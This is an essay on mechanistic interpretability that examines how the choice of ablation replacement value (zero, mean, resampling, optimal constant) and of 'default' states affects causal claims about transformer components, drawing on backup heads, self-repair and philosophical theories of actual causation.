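On certain tokens, a few coordinates of the stream take extremely large values, which researchers call *massive activations*. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that there are typically fewer than ten. They can appear as early as the first layer, stay roughly constant through most of the network, and shrink in the last few layers. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they can be 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and stay nearly the same whatever the input.

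In Qwen3-4B, a single layer creates the massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that after this layer, the residual stream at the affected token keeps almost the same length through the middle layers and almost the same direction across inputs. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations further back, to one coordinate in the input to a particular MLP. The MLP produces them when that coordinate's value passes a certain level.

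These coordinates fit the inertial reading very well. Suppose a coordinate jumps from 2 to 8,000 at layer 6, stays there until layer 33, and then falls back. On the inertial reading, the deviations are the jump and the fall, because those are the points where a layer changes the coordinate. With a fixed default of zero, the coordinate would be deviant at every layer in between, even though no layer changes it there.

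Massive activations may also explain why some layers are hard to skip. In Qwen3-8B, *Programs-of-Layers* found that skipping a block that included layer 6 made accuracy collapse, whereas skipping layers after the 25th was roughly neutral. Garcia could not get a finite KL divergence for the same model when overwriting weights between layers 5 and 6, or 6 and 7. The massive activations may first appear around these layers, just as they first appear at a single layer in the smaller Qwen3-4B, but these results don't establish that.

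### Is a layer more like a force or like digestion?

The case for the inertial reading rests mainly on the architecture. The stream keeps its value exactly when a layer adds nothing, whatever that value is and however we rotate the coordinates. The skipping experiments add some support, especially where skipping a layer worked better than applying a wrong update.

Hitchcock himself treats working digestion as a default, which suggests a good objection. Like digestion, a layer keeps working unless someone stops it, and training has adapted the later layers to what that layer usually adds. On this view, the layer's usual contribution is the default, and skipping the layer is the deviation.

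In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence that later layers rely on the usual contribution of earlier ones. They argue that removing a layer harms a model largely because the layers after it receive states unlike those in training. They replace each removed layer with an estimate of its contribution, Ax + b, fitting the matrix A and the constant b to the original model's activations.

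With a quarter of the layers removed, the correction raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.3% to 59.1% under one method of choosing the layers, but by only one percentage point under another. The full model scored 71.0%. In Vicuna-7B, the correction's effect ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 4.4.

In *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (2024), Siddiqui and colleagues tested an even simpler correction, replacing a removed block's contribution with its average, which is the same vector for every input. For the initial blocks, this improved accuracy on the MMLU test by up to 5 percentage points. A default of zero seems least plausible for these blocks because the rest of the network depends so heavily on them.

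A defender of the inertial reading could reply that a default needn't be harmless. A physiologist may regard death as the default and still think that a great deal changes when a heart stops. The damage may also come from losing the layer's computation rather than from unfamiliar states. Su and colleagues tested this for the extra damage caused by removing nearby layers together. The extra damage remained when they replaced each removed layer's contribution with its average, so they attribute it to the lost computation.

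We could combine the two views by letting the default include the layer's average contribution, m(l):

Def(x(l+1)) = x(l) + m(l)

This resembles a boat in a steady current, whose default is to drift. If the stream enters as (2, 1) and the average contribution is (0.8, 0), its default value on leaving is (2.8, 1). An actual value of (3, 1) then deviates from the default by only 0.2.

But an average can poorly describe what a layer usually does. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to erase part of the existing stream. A layer that always removed a tenth of the stream would add (−1, 0) to a stream of (10, 0), and (1, 0) to a stream of (−10, 0). If the two streams were equally common, the layer's average contribution would be zero, although it would never add zero to either.

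If we instead made the default contribution −0.1 times the stream, which describes this layer exactly, the layer would never deviate from its default. We could then no longer identify the inputs on which it does something unusual. The same would happen with any layer if we put its whole function into the default.

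## Can a replacement value stand in for a missing default?

Researchers need a replacement value to ablate a component, whether or not it has a default. ReLU neurons can output exactly zero, but most of the heads and layers that researchers ablate have no value that is so clearly a default. Hall's remarks about why-questions help explain what researchers are choosing when they pick a value for these components.

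Hall points out that when a "why?" question doesn't name an alternative, people hear it as asking for a contrast with the default. Suppose someone asks why a lift is on the fourth floor. In a building where idle lifts return to the ground floor, the question means "why is it there rather than on the ground floor?", and it's enough to answer that somebody called it. In a building where a lift waits wherever the last passenger got out, the same question is incomplete, because "why the fourth floor rather than the third?" and "why the fourth floor rather than the tenth?" could have different answers.

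"Ablating this head lowered accuracy by 30 points" is like a "why?" question with no stated contrast. Words like "ablate", "remove" and "knock out" suggest that the head was on and the researchers switched it off. If the head has an off state and they used it, the report is complete. Otherwise, the report leaves out what the head's normal activation was compared with, and a reader who assumes "rather than being off" ends up with a claim that nobody tested. Adding "rather than zero" would complete the report, but adding "rather than its mean" would not, because the mean depends on which inputs were averaged.

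### Three ways to supply the contrast

Hall's discussion leaves three options for questions like "what if this part had been different?", and the common kinds of ablation roughly match them.

| Option | Kind of ablation | What replaces the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Return the part to its default | Zero, mean or another constant | One fixed value, whatever the input |
| Run through the alternatives | Resampling | Values the component takes on other inputs |
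| Name the contrast | Counterfactual ablation | The component's value on a chosen paired input |

A constant belongs in the first row only if it is the default, and zero does not automatically qualify. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that because every component adds its output to the residual stream, setting the output to zero is equivalent to deleting the component. Setting it to the mean is equivalent to replacing the component with a bias. Deleting a part is different from returning it to its default. For example, Victim's default is to have working digestion, and removing his stomach would not restore it.

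Resampling also differs a little from Hall's second option, because researchers who resample usually report an average, while Hall would keep the answers for the different colours of his four-coloured automaton separate. Suppose replacing one head's output raises the loss by 1 whichever alternative they use, while replacing another's raises it by 10 for one alternative in ten and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The average increase is 1 for both heads, although the prediction depends on them in very different ways.

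The third option is easiest to see in a task called *indirect object identification*. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". To build a paired input, researchers can either replace the names with random, distinct ones or swap the roles, so that John gives the apple and the right answer is "Mary". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the role swap. If a head only records which names appear in the sentence, random names will change its output a lot, but swapping the roles may hardly change it. Researchers can use random names to study why the model said "John" rather than some name from another sentence, and the role swap to study why it said "John" rather than "Mary".

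Named contrasts make claims precise, but Li and Janson (2024) identify several drawbacks in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Researchers have to devise a suitable pairing for every task, and some tasks may not have one. The paired input also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value can still carry useful information about the original input. Li and Janson call this a *partial* ablation. In a *total* ablation, such as zero, mean or resample ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the input.

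### Deleting information and adding it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component's real value carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the information the new value carries instead. The new value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the information from other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

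A small example shows the second kind of spoofing. Suppose two units, h1 and h2, are both 1 on half of the inputs and both −1 on the other half, and the model outputs their product. The output is always 1. If we fix h1 at 1, the output becomes −1 whenever h2 is −1. The error comes from combining values of h1 and h2 that never occur together in the original model. It can't come from lost information about the input, because the correct output is the same for every input.

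The distinction between deletion and spoofing is close to one that Hall draws for a different purpose. His reductions may remove things from the actual situation, as deletion does, but may not add things to it, as spoofing does. For example, they may not add a burglar who was never there. In a neuron diagram, returning a neuron to its dormant state guarantees that the change to that neuron is only a removal. An activation without a default has no value with that guarantee, so a researcher can at best look for one that adds little.

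Li had raised this worry with Davies and Nadeau before naming it with Janson. An appendix to their paper *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and so send a strong signal of its own. It suggests that the mean better represents missing information, because it is the most general estimate of an unknown value, but acknowledges that the mean may also be unlike anything the model normally produces.

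Their experiment tried to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text by cutting connections between components. They trained a mask to choose which of 11,611 connections to cut, once with zero as the replacement and once with the mean:

| | Connections cut | Average toxicity after toxic prompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.453 | 4.264 |
| Zero | 12 | 0.328 | 4.280 |
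| Mean | 84 | 0.280 | 4.180 |

The difference may be because each zero does more than withhold information, so fewer are needed to disrupt a behaviour. If so, "these 12 connections are responsible for toxicity" is partly a claim about the effect of feeding the model zeros. The comparison is confounded, though, because Li and colleagues weighted the toxic examples differently in the two training runs.

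García-Carrasco and colleagues found a clearer difference when they pruned GPT-2 small for single tasks. They ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed it if the model's predictions changed by less than a chosen threshold. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33%, keeping only two attention heads and all the MLPs, and it still got every validation example right. They suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components into unfamiliar states. The discarded heads could therefore be replaced with constants on this task, but zero often did not work.

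### The least harmful constant

If some constants add less than others, we could search for the best one. Li and Janson do this with a method they call *optimal ablation*. Let M(X) be the model's prediction on an input X, and let M(X, a) be its prediction when the component is fixed at a. For a chosen task, the optimal constant is:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

E is the average over the task's inputs, and the loss L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original model's. The method therefore tests whether ablation changes the model's predictions, not whether those predictions are correct. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson usually start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by gradient descent.

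They prove that no total ablation can have a lower expected loss. Write g(a) for the expected loss when the component is fixed at a. Suppose that another method draws its replacement A at random, without regard to the input. Whenever the draw happens to be a, the expected loss is g(a), because the draw gives no hint about which input the model is processing. The method's overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over its draws. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so:

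E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the draw is always the same.

We can check this with the unit from an earlier section whose activation h is 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four equally common inputs. The next unit computes 2h + 1, so it normally produces 1, 1, 1 and 9. Let the loss be the squared difference from those values:

| Replacement for h | Loss on each of the first three inputs | Loss on the fourth input | Average loss |
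|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 16 |
| 1 (the mean) | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | 48 |
| Resampled from the four inputs | 16 | 48 | 24 |

Resampling uses 0 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so its loss of 24 is the average of 16, 16, 16 and 48. The optimal constant here is the mean because the loss is squared and the next unit is linear. In a transformer, the loss need not be squared and the later layers need not be linear, so the best constant can be far from the mean.

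Li and Janson use the proof to separate their two kinds of harm. Every total ablation removes all the information that the component gives later layers about the input. If zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage can't be due to missing information, so they attribute all of it to spoofing. They don't claim that the damage from a* is pure deletion, because every available value might cause some spoofing. In the extreme case of the two units that multiply together, the best constant for h1 under squared loss is 0, which gives an average loss of 1 although there was no useful information to delete.

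On the indirect-object task, the differences were large. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, one at a time, and compared the loss from the optimal constant with the loss from other methods:

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
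| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual (random names) | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the component's output with a constant that carried just as little information about the prompt, and mean ablation did three times as much. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero, rather than from losing what the component contributed.

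The last column compares how the methods rank the components. Optimal ablation's ranking is closest to that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods where a good pairing exists. This is some evidence that a carefully chosen constant can replace a named contrast, which would remove the need to construct pairs. But the evidence comes from one task on one small model, and that task is among the easiest to build pairs for.

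### Is the optimal constant a default?

Of the five tests for a default, the optimal constant passes one that the mean fails. If the network stores h + 3 or h² instead of h, the optimal constant changes to match, and the next unit receives the same value as before. This is because the optimal constant is defined by its effect on the model's predictions, regardless of the number that represents it. Moving a bias from an attention head to its layer makes no difference either.

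Li and Janson's constant otherwise looks little like a default. It depends on what happens downstream of the component, not on what the component would do if left alone, and nothing makes the component return to it. Like the mean, it also fails the test based on Menzies's account, because there may be no input that produces it.

The best constant to replace h with depends on the task's inputs and can change with the loss, so being the best replacement doesn't make it h's default. Similarly, if a station clock had to stop, the time that caused the fewest missed trains would depend on the timetable and on when passengers tend to look up, and we wouldn't call it the clock's resting state. The best constant for h is 1 if all four inputs are equally common, 0 if the task includes only the first three, and 2 if it includes only the last two. These values assume squared loss. With absolute loss,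 the best constant for all four inputs is 0, which gives an average loss of 2, while the mean gives 3.

The constant also fails the inheritance test, which requires a component to be at its default when everything feeding into it is at its default. In the example where h1 and h2 multiply together, the best constant for each is 0, which would make their product 0. But the product is 1 on every input, so its best constant is 1. Fixing both units at 1 would do no harm. The best constant for a component on its own can therefore be a poor choice when researchers ablate several components together.

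Halpern and Hitchcock's norms of proper functioning support a* only as a norm for the rest of the model, since a* is in a sense the value with which the rest of the model functions best. Similarly, a hospital that loses a surgeon may function best with a particular replacement, but we can't infer from this what the surgeon does on a normal day.

The method has a more basic mismatch with token causation, which concerns what happened on one occasion. If the "task" is a single prompt, the component's actual value on that prompt gives a loss of zero, so it is an optimal constant and, by this method, no component matters. To get a useful answer, we have to find the constant on a wider set of prompts and apply it to the single prompt. But the proof covers only the average over the wider set. In the example, the optimal constant has a loss of 4 on each of the first three inputs, where setting the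 component to zero would have done no harm.

The choice of set also determines what counts as information. The prompts in the indirect-object task all have a similar form, so a head might give the same output on every one, signalling that the next word should be a name. A constant could replace that head perfectly, so the head's measured importance would be zero even if the model couldn't do the task without the signal. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence. In another task, if most of the right answers were "yes", a constant in a late layer could recover most of the model's predictions by pushing it towards "yes", because the constant would carry information about the task despite carrying none about any particular input.

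Optimal ablation can partly stand in for a default. It gives "without this component" a definite meaning and minimizes what the replacement adds, at least on average. This is enough to answer Li and Janson's own question of how well the model could have done on a task without the component.

A replacement value a* for one head isn't enough for the philosophers' tests, which need defaults for other variables too. In one of Hall's reductions, every variable has either its actual value or its default, but if we fix a head at a*, many later activations will have neither. For Hitchcock's test, we would also need to know whether the model's prediction had returned to its own default. We could define that default as the best constant prediction for the task, but fixing a single head at a* would almost never produce exactly that prediction. Nearly every causal network would then fail to be self-contained,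 so TC would not apply.

### What researchers do in practice

Researchers have not settled on one replacement value. García-Carrasco and colleagues mention a proposal to make zero the gold standard for interpretability, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero arbitrary. In the experiments described earlier, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2025) used only zero, Su and colleagues (2026) tried both zero and the average, and Fesser and colleagues (2026) compared several replacements.

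*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, first posted in May 2026 and later revised, is a useful test of how much the choice of replacement value matters. It examines whether different tasks have different *circuits*, the small sets of components that seem to carry out a particular task. The six tasks include addition, indirect-object identification and science questions.

The study uses one contrast to select a circuit and another to test it. It selects components using a named contrast, scoring each one by how much its activation differs between a prompt and an altered version, and by how strongly that difference should affect the answer. It then tests the circuit by setting the selected components to zero. A component can enter the circuit because its activation differs between 47 + 63 and another sum, then pass the test because setting it to zero disrupts the model.

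The tests produce two measures:

- *Necessity* compares the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating an equally large random set of other components. The study divides the difference by the model's original accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the other tasks' circuits.

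In the original version, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were mostly not specific to their tasks. Ablating the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99 percentage points, but so did ablating the circuits for other tasks.

Spoofing could explain a result like that. If zeros in a few important MLP blocks throw the later layers into confusion, every task will suffer whichever circuit the zeros were meant to remove. The revised version of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore repeats the tests with the mean. It also adds circuits made of single MLP neurons. The table gives averages over five models and six tasks, for two methods of scoring components, EAP-IG and RelP:

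| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The main conclusions stayed the same after the change. Circuits of neurons were still specific to their tasks, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks were still hardly specific to theirs. The overall necessity scores barely changed.

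Some details did change. For neuron circuits found with RelP, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. Neuron circuits also looked more specific with the mean than with zero. We would expect this if using zeros does some damage to all tasks alike and using the mean does less.

Agreement between zero and the mean is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out spoofing. In Li and Janson's results, replacing a component with its mean does about three times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, at least for single components on one task. Both zero and the mean could therefore exaggerate the effect of ablating a whole MLP block. More modestly, the study tried two of the alternatives, as Hall would recommend when there is no default, and its main findings hold for both.

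### Choosing variables that have a zero

Another response to a missing default is to describe the network with different variables. The revised study also does this for Gemma-2-2B, using *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector (here the residual stream) as a combination of *latents*. There are many latents, but only a few are active at once. Researchers often interpret each latent as a feature of the text.

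The study used about 16,000 latents per layer, with roughly 100 active on a typical token. A latent is exactly zero whenever its input is below a learned threshold, so zero is an off state for a latent much as it is for a ReLU neuron. Ablating a latent by setting it to zero therefore puts it in its usual state, and "without this latent" has a fairly natural meaning, as "without this neuron firing" does in one of Lewis's diagrams.

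Circuits made of latents were about as specific as circuits made of neurons. Ablating a task's own latent circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating another task's did, compared with 29.7% for neurons. But the latent circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons.

The off state is a property of the latents, though, and the model computes with the residual stream. Setting a latent to zero subtracts a vector from the stream, and the result may be one the model would never produce. The latents also failed to capture some of the stream's variance, ranging from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one, and the study kept the part of the stream they missed fixed while ablating them. If that part still carries the information an ablated latent carried, later layers receive conflicting information, which is another case of spoofing.

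## Does the choice of default change which components count as causes?

Language models contain something like the backup poisoner in Early Preemption. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, later components make up for much of the loss. This *self-repair*, or backup behaviour, is a realistic case for testing whether the choice of default changes which components count as causes.

### Heads that take over

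Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered the behaviour while studying how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, in which it must choose the right name from two. They traced the answer to three late heads, which they called Name Movers because they attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

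Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing the right name to the output. The researchers called the eight of these heads with the most direct influence Backup Name Movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled Name Movers, while the others had behaved differently, such as by copying both names equally.

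Wang and colleagues suspected that *dropout* was responsible, because this training method switches off random parts of a network and so would reward a model for having backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters that had trained without dropout. They replaced the output of whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Afterwards, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's answer, and late MLPs, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less. These changes were strongest for the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

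In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also looked for self-repair by ablating single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the fall in that score after ablation. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect.

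Perhaps 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, without any backup component. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up what is left. Another part came from *anti-erasure*. If one component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also prevents the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the Name Movers promote.

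### Was the backup dormant?

Researchers disagree about whether backup heads are idle until they are needed, as Backup is in the poisoning story.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backup heads as dormant. They prove that no method that examines components one at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the Name Movers are removed. It had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

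In their experiments, removing the three Name Movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups became more active, but their contribution of 0.57 in the intact model means they were already somewhat active before the removal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons gradually instead of deleting it.

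Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. On their scale, 4 is a dose of 1, the midpoint of 3 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the −1 that the false statement produces. Zero would be a different dose for another pair of statements, so a researcher who uses zero ablation doesn't control how strong the intervention is.

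Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later units, mostly chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The contribution of 68 of them changed roughly linearly as the dose went from 1 to −1. A component that stays at rest until the signal falls below some level would produce a bend. In 52 of the 68, which they call *counterweights*, the contribution rose as the core signal fell. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B pushed against the right answer by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 once the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

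Seven of the ten testable heads on the indirect-object task also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, since a head can contribute a little in the intact model and steadily more as the Name Movers weaken. But it makes the comparison with a poisoner waiting his turn less exact.

### Which causes does ablation miss?

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) identifies backup heads as a case of preemption and argues that single ablations systematically miss redundant causes. He distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, as with the two poisoners. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also warns that, because of overdetermination, unchanged behaviour after an intervention doesn't show that a component played no part.

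According to Mueller, ablating components one at a time would find the main component in a case of preemption, but not its backup. I think this is right only when the backup compensates partly. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component doesn't change the output, so the method misses the component that produced it. The simple theory is wrong about Assassin in the same way.

Missing the backup is a different kind of error. Most people would say that Backup did not kill Victim, so an experiment that doesn't identify him as a cause of the death is right about token causation. But it misses part of the mechanism, which we need to know to predict what would happen if Assassin failed.

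Mueller recommends ablating components in combination and injecting high activations into inactive components. He notes that overdetermination had not yet been demonstrated in large language models, where several components usually add to an effect and each makes a measurable difference.

### A small model with a backup

A model with four variables is enough to show how defaults affect the verdict. C is the main head's contribution to the right answer, B is the backup's contribution, and G is a cue in the prompt that tells the model a name is needed. R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The equations are:

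- C = 3
- G = 1
- B = max(0, 2.4G − 0.8C)
- R = 1 if C + B is above 1, and otherwise R = 0

We limit C to values of zero or more, because a large negative value such as −10 would make the answer wrong in spite of the backup. There are four situations to compare:

| Situation | C | G | B | C + B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Main head at zero | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
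| No cue | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No cue and main head at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting C to 0 raises the backup to 2.4, and the answer is still right. The answer therefore doesn't depend on C, even though the main head supplied the whole contribution before the change.

On Hall's account, C is a cause if the answer depends on C in some reduction, a variant in which every variable has its actual or default value. Let the default be 0 for C, B and R. If the default for G is also 0, the "no cue" row is a reduction. The main head still contributes 3 there and the answer is still right, but the answer depends on C, as the last row shows. C is therefore a cause. If the default for G is 1, no reduction removes the cue. The answer doesn't depend on C as long as the cue is present, so C is not a cause.

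There are reasonable arguments for both defaults. Most text doesn't call for a name at that point, which suggests that the cue is a deviation. But every prompt in the indirect-object task contains the cue, so someone who studies only that task could treat it as a background condition, like digestion in the poisoning story. The network does the same computation under either default, but with G = 0 as the default, the backup is like a second fielder who had to get into position behind the one who catches the ball, while with G = 1 it is like a brick wall that was already there.

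### When the backup has no floor

The verdict also depends on B being exactly zero while the main head is active. Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights can push against the right answer, so suppose we remove the floor and write B = 2.4G − 0.8C. With the cue present, B is the same as before for every value of C from 0 to 3. But without the cue, a main head at 3 would make B −2.4, which is neither its actual value nor its default. The variant is therefore no longer a reduction, and C is not a cause on Hall's account whichever default we choose for G. The two versions lead to different verdicts, but an experiment that only weakened the main head on prompts with the cue couldn't distinguish them.

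We might not be able to vary C and G separately in a real network either. Rushing and Nanda found that some backup heads also move names on ordinary text without ablation, and they suggest that main and backup heads respond to a shared signal. We could represent this in the small model by writing C = 3G. Removing the cue would then silence both heads, so no reduction would show that C is a cause. The earlier example in which one phone call prepares both Assassin and Backup has the same structure, and here too we would need another variable that affects only the backup, and a default for it.

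### Hitchcock's thesis and the backup's default

Hitchcock's thesis doesn't settle whether C is a cause of R if 0 is the default for C, B and R, because the network connecting C to R is not self-contained and the answer doesn't depend on C. The network contains C, B and R, while G stays at its actual value of 1. When C takes its default value, B rises to 2.4, which is deviant.

With other defaults, the thesis would give a verdict. Suppose we treat the cue as part of the background and set the defaults for B and R to the values they would normally take with the main head at zero. B's default is then 2.4, R's default is the right answer, and the network is self-contained. The answer doesn't depend on C, so the thesis now implies that C is not a cause.

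Whether C counts as a cause in Gallow's later theory also depends on the default of the backup, B, but in a different way. If B's default is 0, its actual value of 0 is a default step, which we may leave out when tracing the process from C. Setting C to 0 without changing B makes the answer wrong, so C is a cause. If B's default is 2.4, its value of 0 is a deviant step, which we have to include. B then changes when C is set to 0 and the answer stays right, so C is not a cause.

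### Holding the backup where it was

We can avoid choosing a default for the backup by holding it at its actual value. In the small model, B was 0, so we keep it there and set C to 0. The total falls to 0 and the answer is wrong, so C is a cause whatever the defaults for B and G are.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the intuition behind this kind of test as asking whether the effect would depend on the cause if we ignored the backup process. Halpern's modified version of the definition he developed with Pearl makes this precise by letting us hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the definition to a refused loan. Changing only the applicant's gender doesn't change the decision, because a later check then gives a different result. If we hold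 the check at its actual result, changing the gender does change the decision, so gender counts as a cause.

Researchers can easily run this test on a neural network by recording the backup's output in the intact model and restoring it after the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight documented backups, the average logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. It fell by 0.90 when they used eight heads selected by their own method.

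The test still needs a replacement value for C. Setting C to zero makes the answer wrong in the small model, but suppose the main head's mean contribution over some set of prompts is 1.5. Setting C to this mean instead makes the total 1.5, and the answer stays right. Halpern's definition would still count C as a cause, because it only requires that some value of C would change the answer. But as we saw earlier, that is a very weak requirement for a continuous activation.

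Holding later components fixed can also produce unwanted causes. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple model of erasure in which one component adds x to a score and a later one adds −x. If x is 3, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. Holding the second component at −3 and setting x to 0 makes the score −3, so the first component counts as a cause of the score's being 0. But without the first component's contribution, the second would have subtracted nothing, and the score would still have been 0. This is another short circuit, and Hall's account avoids the verdict by letting the second component respond to the change in the first.

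### What is the default answer?

In the small model, the default was a wrong answer, with no stated reason for that choice. A language model produces a score for every possible next token, so it has no obvious equivalent of giving no answer.

The choice of default matters even without a backup. Suppose the network gives the right answer (R = 1) whenever the head's value C is above 1, and C is 3. If a wrong answer is the default, setting C to its default of 0 also returns R to its default, so the network is self-contained and, by Hitchcock's thesis, the head caused the right answer. If a right answer is the default, setting C to 0 makes R deviant. The right answer depends only parasitically on the head, which prevented an error as an antidote prevents a death.

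If the default is what usually happens, GPT-2 small's default is to prefer the right name, because Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3% of their prompts. A tie between the names (a logit difference of zero) seems a better default if we ask what the model would do without information about them. But a tie between "Mary" and "John" doesn't specify the logits of the other tokens, and a different pair of words would give a different default. The most common next word in English is another possible default, but it would make almost any name a deviation.

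A contrastive question, such as why the model produced "Mary" rather than "John", specifies an alternative output. But it doesn't give the output a resting state or determine which values to use for the intermediate components.

### Whether, or how much?

In the small model, the answer changes from right to wrong at a total of 1. If we raise this threshold to 2.5, setting C to 0 leaves a total of 2.4, so the answer is wrong. C is now a cause even on the simple theory, although both heads contribute the same amounts as before. It may therefore be better to ask how much the main head contributed than whether it caused the answer.

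Li and Janson's optimal ablation measures importance by degree, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes newer methods that score whole circuits in this way. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. These scores measure the size of an effect, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's graded causation ranks causes by the normality of their witnesses.

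A graded answer fits the measurements on the indirect-object task well. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the Name Movers lowered the average logit difference by 0.28, or 11%. With the documented backups held at their original outputs, the total drop was about 0.85, or 33%. The average still favoured the right name in both cases, so a yes-or-no test on the average would miss the Name Movers' contribution.

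But the size of an effect depends on how we treat the backup. In the small model, setting C to 0 lowers the total by 0.6 if B can respond and by 3 if we hold B fixed. Both numbers are correct, but we have to specify what happens to B before we can call either one C's contribution. Rushing and Nanda raise the same difficulty when they ask whether a head with a large direct effect, whose removal is perfectly repaired, is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

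Mueller considers the objection that the problems he raises arise only for yes-or-no causation, and replies that they remain when effects are continuous. For example, two neurons may each alone push a third close to its maximum, so removing either one has only a small effect. He adds that researchers often turn continuous scores back into yes-or-no claims by including in a circuit only the components that score above some threshold.

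### Is dependence enough for interpretability?

Arguably, interpretability researchers don't need to settle any of this. They can report how the output depends on each component under stated interventions, and leave philosophers to decide what counts as a cause. Mueller comes close to this view. He thinks counterfactual methods are sufficient for neural networks, as long as researchers interpret them correctly, because it is so easy to intervene on a network. For him, the practical difficulty is finding the important combinations among so many components.

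This reply works well for most purposes, because people can get the numbers they need without deciding whether the cue is a deviation. In the small model, a researcher could report that the total is 3 in the intact network, 2.4 with C at zero, and 0 with C at zero and B held fixed. Someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs the second number, which shows that removing the main head won't be enough. The third number is needed to find out which head produced the answer in the intact network.

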